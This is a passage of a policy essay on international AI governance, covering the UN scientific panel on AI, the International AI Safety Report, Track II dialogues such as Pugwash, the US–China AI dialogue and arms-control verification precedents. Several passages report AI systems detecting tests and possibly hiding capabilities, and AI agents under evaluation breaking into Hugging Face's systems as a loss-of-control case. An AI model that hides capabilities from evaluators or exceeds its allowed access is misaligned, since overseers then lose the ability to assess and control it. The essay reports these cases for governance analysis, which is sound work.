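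The narrower report already had a prototype. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union launched what became the International AI Safety Report, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and a secretariat in the British government. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the authors decide the final text, which does not bind governments.

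More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. When ministers and researchers discussed it later that month, Bengio singled out the rapid rise of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, as a notable change since 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

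Even this faster procedure has had trouble keeping up with AI development. Writing on the first full edition ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced o3, which did much better on several reasoning tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication in January. In October and November 2025 the team published two short "key updates" between the annual editions, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

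### The UN panel

The United Nations then set up its own panel through the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. The resolution provides for 40 experts, who serve for three years in their personal capacity and review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add thematic briefs. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy.

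The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI. That probably made agreement easier, but much of what the American and Chinese governments fear about falling behind is military, so the panel can only partly inform their decisions about whether to race.

States agreed on all this without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union was most concerned with the panel's scientific independence, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, wanted help building those countries' own capacity.

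The appointments went less smoothly. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

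The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and told the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about where an agreed body of evidence might lead, which a government that expects to win a race has reason to worry about. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also reports the other reservations. Ukraine's delegate said that the Russian nominee had close links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain's delegate voted for the list of nominees but asked the members to publish rules on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. China's delegate asked them to make capacity-building a "core issue".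 Judging by that meeting, neither of the two leading AI powers was looking to the panel for help in slowing down.

The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The membership leans towards computing. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, has described her colleagues as physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, plus a philosopher and herself. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from companies, governments and civil society as well as universities. Policy researchers are a minority, which may matter little for describing what AI can do but matters more for judging which rules work. The panel's first report found the evidence on that question thin.

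The resulting design departs from the Carnegie proposals. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to use its strength, the involvement of governments, and warned against a purely technical, scientist-led UN process. They feared it would dilute the treatment of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The UN chose something close to such a process. Scientists write the reports, which cover a broad subject, and governments do not approve them. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the staff of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI state that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

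If governments had to approve the panel's summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC, the United States could have blocked any sentence it disliked, or the whole summary. Given how its delegate voted in February, an IPCC for AI might have published nothing by the summer. The existing arrangement gives the scientists freedom, but it also leaves every government free to ignore them. Governments still have some influence over the panel. Under the resolution, it relies on voluntary contributions, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms at the session that opens in September 2027.

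### The first report and the Geneva dialogue

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*.

Much of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concerns health, education, jobs, languages and children. The parts relevant to a race describe how little outsiders know. Developers design most of the safety tests they run on their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Some companies have held back models that exceeded the companies' own risk thresholds, but nobody outside verifies those thresholds. Models can increasingly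 detect when they are being tested, and could hide their capabilities. Most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the staff to assess the most capable systems. The panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and finds that hardly anyone measures whether they work.

The panel supports several of these points by citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired. A government that finds the same conclusion in both documents should not treat them as independent evidence for it. The overlap does save time, and it is close to the sharing of expertise that the Carnegie group recommended.

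The UN report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people from different backgrounds have to negotiate the most contested claims and settle on the minimum they all accept. This makes the report hard to dismiss as alarmist, but it could encourage racing in the two-developer game. Suppose the members' estimates of the chance that racing ends in disaster ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, with an average of 30. (These estimates are hypothetical, and the panel has published no such number.) All the members could sign a statement that the risk was at least 5 per cent. A developer that took 5 per cent as its estimate would still race alone, but one that took 30 per cent would not. Publishing the whole range would avoid this problem, and the panel's mandate to record disagreement as well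 as consensus seems to permit it.

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. The report mostly avoids recommendations, but it calls a UN-based platform for regular talks among developers, states and scientists "one promising option". This is close to a recommendation, and it favours the panel's parent organisation.

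Recommendations were supposed to come from the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. By either count, attendance was broad despite the American objection.

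The agenda in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel's report one hour of plenary time, five days after the report was published. Delegates are unlikely to have had time to consult experts at home. The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which highlighted infrastructure, human rights, unequal access to AI, the protection of children and international cooperation. A chairs' summary records a discussion and does not commit any state to anything. Despite its delays, an IPCC approval session at least makes delegates read the text and defend their objections in front of its authors.

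### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel itself raises the most serious doubt about assessment, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make major decisions, but AI may change so much while they wait for it that they act too late.

The report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, task length will grow roughly 3.3 to 8 times within a year of a finding. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate, and a report published on that schedule would be of historical interest only. Task length is just one measure of capability, and it may not keep growing at this pace, but a six-year cycle would be too long under any plausible slowdown.

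Delay also moves the point at which a slowdown has to begin. In the earlier threshold example, an agency that needed one month to act had to start at a reading of 70 per cent, and each further month of delay lowered that by 5 points. If the agency may also have to wait up to 12 months for an annual report, the figure becomes

70 − (5 × 12) = 10 per cent

and few governments would stop a company whose AI did a tenth of its research. With a wait of at most two months, the agency could start at 60 per cent.

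The panel produced its first thematic brief in roughly two months. In July 2026, Common Dreams reported, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under evaluation there had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published its brief on 21 September, as heads of government were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. It released the brief as an advance unedited version, which it can still revise. An assessment that needs line-by-line approval can't be released that way.

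The brief is also more pointed than the July report. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. In the press release, Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping the agents in this case gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. This makes Carnegie's worry about dilution look less serious, at least for a brief on a single topic. However, the panel was able to work quickly partly because it used other people's work. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel would have had nothing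 to assess if the companies had not made those disclosures.

Short briefs therefore let the panel report sooner once it has evidence, but how soon it gets evidence of an event depends on the companies. The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a reason to send incident reports to a common body, but the panel has no right to demand them. When the brief appeared, Guterres encouraged experts from the leading laboratories and safety institutes to engage further, though their engagement would help only as far as their employers allowed it.

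A brief of this kind also depends on something going wrong first. That is acceptable in aviation, where investigators examine each crash and the lessons prevent later ones. It is less acceptable for a technology whose worst failure might leave nobody able to apply the lessons. To be useful before such a failure, a panel would have to estimate how likely it is. The brief gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. That is honest, given how little is known, but it means neither developer in the game learns whether the risk is above or below 20 per cent.

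The ozone treaty suggests settling the response in advance. Member states agreed on review dates and a quick way to tighten the limits before they knew what the engineers would report, so a new finding did not require a new negotiation. Governments could likewise agree now on what they would do if a panel found that AI had reached a certain level of automated research. They would still argue over whether it had reached that level, but they would have less left to settle.

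### Looking for a changed decision

It is hard to show that either AI panel has changed a decision. The most likely candidate came on the day of the brief, when 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They called on states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passed a capability threshold. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported the brief and the declaration together. But the brief can hardly have prompted the declaration, because drafting a text for 22 countries takes more than an afternoon. The brief and the declaration were probably both responses to the same events of the summer, though the panel's earlier report may have made some of the signatories more receptive.

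OpenAI's pause in September has a similar problem as evidence of the panel's influence, because the company was reacting to its own agents' actions, which it knew about before any panel did. Company scientists will usually learn of such actions before a panel does. The panel can add an account that other companies and governments have some reason to trust, since OpenAI did not write it.

It would be unfair to expect much more from a body that began work in March 2026. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments took another seven years to agree to binding emission targets at Kyoto. But a comparable wait would be far too long for AI if capabilities keep doubling within months.

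The next test for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will be the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page announces a full annual report for that meeting. The resolution requires the meeting's co-chairs to hold consultations among governments and look for "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. Negotiators will then have a reason to adopt or dispute specific sentences from the panel's report, which nobody had to do in Geneva.

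## Unofficial dialogues between experts from rival countries

A government that distrusts its rival may discount a scientific assessment that the rival's scientists helped to write. Track II dialogues address that distrust more directly. Experts from the rival countries meet in private, often for years, and can discuss motives and possible bargains as well as evidence. They don't have to publish anything.

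Supporters claim these meetings produce or spread policy ideas. Participants know what worries their own governments but don't speak for them, so they can explore a bargain that an official could not mention without appearing to offer it. They can also take home an argument that the other side developed first. Supporters also claim the meetings build trust, because people who meet repeatedly learn what the other side intends and whether it means what it says.

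Neither effect matters unless it spreads beyond the meeting, a process that Track II specialists call transfer. A participant with a new idea has to reach somebody with the power to act on it before the decision is made. Trust has to spread too, because two scientists who trust each other do not decide what their governments build.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, saw that it is hard to choose participants for such dialogues. People close to the leadership can pass on what they have learned, but they are less free to change their minds than independent people, who may have no access to leaders.

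The two-developer game shows why independence matters for trust. Suppose A puts the chance of B's restraint at 60 per cent, just short of the 2/3 it needs to hold back, and A's envoy returns from a dialogue and reports that B's people seemed sincere. Suppose also, hypothetically, that a B that will hold back makes this impression 90 per cent of the time, and a B that secretly plans to race makes it 50 per cent of the time. A's estimate should then become

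(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 73 per cent

and A should hold back. If B chooses and coaches its delegates so carefully that they seem sincere 80 per cent of the time even when B plans to race, the estimate rises only to 63 per cent and A should still race.

### Pugwash and missile defence

The best-known Track II dialogue is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They began in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first meeting. Eminent scientists came from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

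Supporters of Track II dialogues often credit Pugwash with a part in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory with missiles that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. It allowed each only two defensive sites, which they cut to one in 1974, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Limiting defensive weapons can make sense because they can make both a crisis and the arms race more dangerous. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the victim's. The victim could still strike back with 200, which should be enough to deter an attack. If each side also had defences that could stop 200 warheads, the side that struck first would escape retaliation, so in a crisis both would be afraid to wait. To ensure that 200 warheads got through, each side would need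 400 to survive an attack, and therefore 2,000 to start with.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues of this at Pugwash and related meetings. He argues that the Soviet scientists then took the argument to their leaders, who agreed to limits partly because of it.

### Where the argument came from

The Americans arrived at the Pugwash meetings with the argument against missile defence and set out to convince the Soviet delegates. There is no evidence that the argument originated at the meetings.

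Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) describes the American arms control specialists of the late 1950s and early 1960s as an epistemic community, a term Haas defined in the same journal issue. Physicists such as Jerome Wiesner, who knew what radars and interceptors could do, worked with social scientists such as the economist Thomas Schelling, who had analysed how each side's fear of a surprise attack could provoke one. They met in university seminars in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and at a long summer study in 1960. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out much of the resulting theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and President Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser the same year.

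Adler's history suggests that scientists and policy researchers had to work together at home before talks with foreign experts could achieve much. The case against missile defence required both the physics of interception and the theory of deterrence.

The community did not control American policy, however. President Nixon decided to build a missile defence system in 1969 although many prominent physicists opposed it, and the Senate let him go ahead only because the vice-president broke a tie.

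Pugwash came closer to producing a new idea in another case. At its London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests. The idea reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who in December offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections should accompany them, and the test ban of 1963 left underground tests legal.

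### From American scientists to Soviet scientists

There is strong evidence that the meetings changed minds about missile defence. In January 1964 Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical, but later that year he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after this change attributed it to informal meetings in between. He is only one person, but he was an important one, and few records of Soviet scientists' private views survive.

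Pugwash may have mattered less than the contacts it made possible. Evangelista found that the Americans did not get enough time with their Soviet colleagues at the main conferences but did at smaller meetings, including those of a Soviet-American study group on disarmament that grew out of Pugwash. At these meetings, the Americans could return to the subject several times and answer objections.

Trust between scientists seems to have helped the argument for limiting missile defences spread. At the meetings, the Americans could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union, to people who had known them long enough to judge whether they meant it. The Soviet scientists might have come to the same view without any meetings, since they could read American journals, but American articles mostly discussed American interests. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped design the Soviet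 hydrogen bomb, never attended Pugwash and still urged the Soviet leadership in July 1967 to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences, but he was unusually independent.

It is less clear whether the scientists' dialogue gave the two governments more confidence in each other. The treaty let each side watch the other with its own satellites, so neither had to rely on the good faith the scientists had established.

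### From Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders

The evidence becomes much weaker at this point, although Soviet participants did have opportunities to influence policy. Some had personal or institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, to Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin, or to the arms control commission. Others worked under senior scientists whom those leaders respected. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the disarmament study group in December 1967. Political leaders also noticed when a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits at a conference that year and a military official argued against them.

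The Soviet government watched Pugwash closely because it had hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. At least one participant worked for the KGB. This surveillance made Soviet delegates less free to speak in the early years, but it also gave the leadership a regular source of information about the Americans' arguments.

Hardly any record exists of a Pugwash scientist making the case directly to a Soviet leader. Soviet secrecy could explain this gap, so it is not strong evidence against such conversations, but the link remains unproved. When Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he rejected the American case for limits with some anger. About a year later his government agreed to negotiate, and it came to use the language of strategic stability. This change is consistent with both Evangelista's account and the possibility that Soviet negotiators adopted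 American terms to make a deal easier.

Brezhnev and Kosygin had other motives too. They wanted an arms control success and better relations with Washington, and by 1969 a treaty would also stop an American system that might turn out better than their own. They could hear the case against missile defence from American officials without any help from scientists. Their technical advisers may have already concluded that effective defence was impossible, so the leaders would have given up very little. Evangelista believes some of them were still optimistic about the technology, which would make the scientists' warnings much more important. Both accounts seem about equally likely on the surviving evidence.

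Pugwash participants may have changed Soviet policy, then, but most probably by strengthening the case for something that leaders already had reasons to do.

### What one success can establish

Pugwash is a natural choice for a case study because people think it succeeded, so a funder cannot use it to estimate how often such dialogues work. It is better evidence of how successful dialogues work and how much they might achieve. A funder who expects most dialogues to fail might still pay for several if one in twenty could contribute to an arms control treaty. Comparing successes with failures is difficult because governments that want an agreement are also more likely to let their scientists attend meetings, so a later agreement may be due to that willingness rather than to the meetings.

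A second case from the same period shows some of what can go wrong. Pugwash had discussed biological weapons since 1959, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At about the same time, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was persuading the leadership to pursue new biological weapons using genetic engineering. The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret programme. Organisers of Track II dialogues look for scientists with the kind of access Ovchinnikov had, but he used it to start a race.

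Even the missile defence treaty did not end the arms race. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile. An agreement on AI could have a similar weakness. If it limited the size of training runs, for example, developers might compete by improving their algorithms instead.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

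The nearest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit. Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Most participants have been computer scientists, but policy researchers have also taken part, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Xue Lan, who chairs a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

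The participants publish a joint statement after each meeting, and the early ones became steadily more specific about institutions:

- At Ditchley Park in England in 2023, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they listed red lines that no AI system should cross. These included copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.
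- In Venice in September 2024, they proposed that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, on warning signs that would trigger action, and on emergency plans.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, with Geoffrey Hinton present, they called for red lines that governments could verify and for developers to provide strong evidence of safety before deploying a system.

In the Beijing statement, experts from rival countries agreed on red lines but named nobody to decide whether one had been crossed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they came close to the line on cyberattacks and perhaps crossed it, depending on how much harm counts as serious. The statement led to no consequences. The line on self-improvement is also unclear, because the statement does not specify how much human supervision is enough. Companies that use AI to help build its successor can say that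 their staff approve and supervise the work.

The Chinese participants probably have better access to political leaders than most American scientists do. For instance, Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. The letter shows that the Chinese leadership respects Yao, but not that it takes his advice on AI safety.

Tracing the dialogues' effect on policy is harder still. Xi now says that AI must always remain under human control, which is also a theme of the Shanghai statement. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative included that demand in October 2023, before the dialogues had published anything. The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles the Venice proposal more closely. But similar warning systems go back to the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, and the summer's accidents gave both governments an obvious reason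 to want one. Showing that the dialogues had influence would require evidence that a participant took the Venice proposal to an official who then used it.

There is also less evidence that these meetings changed minds than there is for Pugwash. Bengio, Russell and Yao were already worried about losing control of AI when they began to meet, so their agreement shows that the concern exists in both countries, but not that the meetings spread it. Chinese and American AI scientists also read each other's papers and attend the same conferences, which makes a special meeting less necessary than it was in 1957. Better evidence of influence would be a sceptic who changed their mind after attending, preferably one who runs a leading laboratory or advises a minister.

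Another dialogue has a slightly better claim to have influenced a decision on AI. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US government had already adopted this as its own policy in 2022. As with missile defence, the dialogue may have helped one side, in this case China, to accept an idea from the other.

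### How to run such a dialogue

Pugwash's experience suggests that organisers should pay for small follow-up meetings rather than spend everything on a large conference. Sceptics are unlikely to change their minds in a plenary session, with colleagues and perhaps minders watching. Organisers also need both of Kelman's kinds of participants, those who can speak freely and those whom officials will listen to, and they need to keep the same people coming back.

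An argument is also more likely to persuade if it appeals to the listener's interests. The American physicists explained how the Soviet Union's own defences could leave it less safe, rather than asking it to make a sacrifice for peace. An AI scientist could similarly argue that a Chinese or American laboratory that races may lose control of its own model before its rival gains anything from the race.

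Choosing a topic is more difficult. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found considerable overlap in concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. These are sensible subjects for a first meeting, but neither side would have to give up much on them, and two governments can use the word "reliability" to mean different things. A dialogue intended to slow a race would eventually have to discuss training runs, military uses and what each side would count as cheating.

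Governments mostly determine when a dialogue becomes useful. The Soviet scientists became useful several years after Udaipur, when their leaders had to choose a negotiating position. A dialogue that starts only when such a decision is imminent will be too late to build the relationships, so a funder has to pay for years without visible results.

### The official US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments now discuss AI officially, which gives experts in unofficial dialogues somewhere to take their ideas. An earlier attempt at official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had no second round. At that meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

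The new dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Four days later, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reported an announcement by China's Commerce Ministry that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during the trade talks. Xi then visited Washington, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for incidents.

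The governments use different names for the subject. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while Xinhua's announcement refers only to artificial intelligence. The difference matters for the incident channel because both sides need to agree on which systems it covers.

Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's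 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was more guarded the same day, mentioning conversations "at a technical level" and calling them "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

Diplomats use "technical level" for any talks among officials below the rank of minister, so Rubio's phrase does not show that scientists took part. The known leaders of the dialogue are economic officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had led the September session. It said that the next session would be on 27 November, that preparations were again under way within the trade talks, and that the two teams had been discussing the agenda and who would attend. In October, a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry whether senior officials would take part, and its spokeswoman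 referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Having Bessent and He in charge has advantages, because they meet often and, unlike most scientists, have the confidence of their presidents. But it also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. American officials regard such controls as separate from safety, but China may see them as the clearest evidence of whether the United States wants restraint or a permanent lead.

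Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the 2024 commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Human involvement also may not mean much control, for example if a person has only ten seconds to approve an attack. VOA quoted Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who warned that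 commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits were clearly defined.

### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but it is unfinished. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

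Nuclear accidents offer a precedent. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border with significant effects on safety. The report should include the time, place and nature of the accident. The Soviet Union had been slow to admit the Chernobyl accident, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout first. An AI incident might leave no such trace abroad, so other countries would depend much more on the honesty of the country where it happened.

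Like the UN panel, the two governments would depend on companies to report incidents. An official who receives a report has to decide within hours whether it describes a serious incident or a failed experiment, and needs scientists' help to do so. A legal adviser would need to know whether the company's information can lawfully go to a foreign government and whether sending it amounts to accepting blame.

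A rival who is alerted that an AI system has escaped and is attacking computers abroad also learns that somebody has built a system able to do so. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such knowledge made close races more dangerous. The channel could reduce the danger by limiting an alert to what the other side needs to protect itself, such as which systems are under attack and how to stop the attack, without a full account of the model.

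A communication channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, and China declined. Regular tests with named staff on both sides would make an answer more likely in an emergency, but a government could still refuse to respond.

Neither government has settled the content of what it says it wants, which gives unofficial experts an opportunity similar to the one Soviet scientists had before the missile talks. A social media account of China's state broadcaster suggested that the November round could discuss standards for classifying and grading AI risks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *王毅：中美有能力发展和管控人工智能* (2026). In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors without government posts, John Thornton of the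 Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that the two countries should discuss rules that could apply worldwide. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Each of these subjects needs a technical test and a rule that officials in both countries can apply. American and Chinese experts could start with the July attack on Hugging Face and decide separately whether it should have triggered an alert, when, and with what information. Their governments could then try to settle any differences between the two answers before the next emergency.

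## Joint research on verification and safety

Two governments can warn each other about accidents without proving anything, but if they promise to slow down, each will want to check what the other is doing, because whoever keeps the promise alone does worst. Verification researchers look for checks that both would accept.

Policy researchers have to work out what each side must prove and what it may keep secret, and scientists have to find a measurement that proves the first without revealing the second. They usually have to go back and forth, because a treaty drafter may ask for proof that no instrument can supply, or military leaders may refuse to allow a physicist's instrument near a missile.

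### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union wanted to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that some canisters might conceal SS-20s.

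The solution, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes, relied on a difference that nobody could see from outside. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off fast neutrons, which pass through a canister wall, so a detector outside could tell the two apart. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases, one for each missile, and Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. That December the governments agreed on a procedure for later inspections:

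1. The inspectors measured the outside of each canister while the other side watched, and both sides recorded the data.
2. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the inspectors accepted the missile as a permitted one.
3. If it was further off, the inspected side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

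If readings rose in proportion to the number of warheads, three warheads would read 200 per cent above one, so a 50 per cent margin left plenty of room for error. The neutron count was also easier for the Soviet Union to accept because it was crude and revealed little beyond whether there was one warhead or three. DeVolpi warned in *Arms Control Treaty Verification* that imaging weapons with neutrons, which can show much more, might reveal things inspectors did not need to know.

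Opening a canister at random guarded against shielding. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, American and Soviet physicists jointly calculated that a radiation counter could detect an ordinary unshielded warhead from tens of metres away (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990). Suppose a base had nine canisters, one of them holding an SS-20 shielded to read like an SS-25. One random opening would have an 11 per cent chance of finding it, and five inspections with one opening each would have a 45 per cent chance, provided the missile stayed there.

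Scientists could also show that a measurement revealed less than officials feared. In 1989 American researchers held a portable gamma-ray detector against a missile launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reported that the measurement revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon, but no detailed information about the warhead's design.

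*The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (Toivanen 2017) found that scientists had developed the INF Treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject. The methods had no effect for some time, but they were ready when the politics changed. They could not preserve the treaty, however. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a new banned missile. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* nevertheless calls the original level of verification unprecedented.

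### A seismic network built before its treaty

The best precedent for long-term joint research is probably the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent twenty years preparing to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so monitors have to detect and locate the tremor and decide which of the two caused it. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that Sweden suggested international cooperation on this to the disarmament conference in Geneva in March 1976, and that the conference set up the Group on 22 July.

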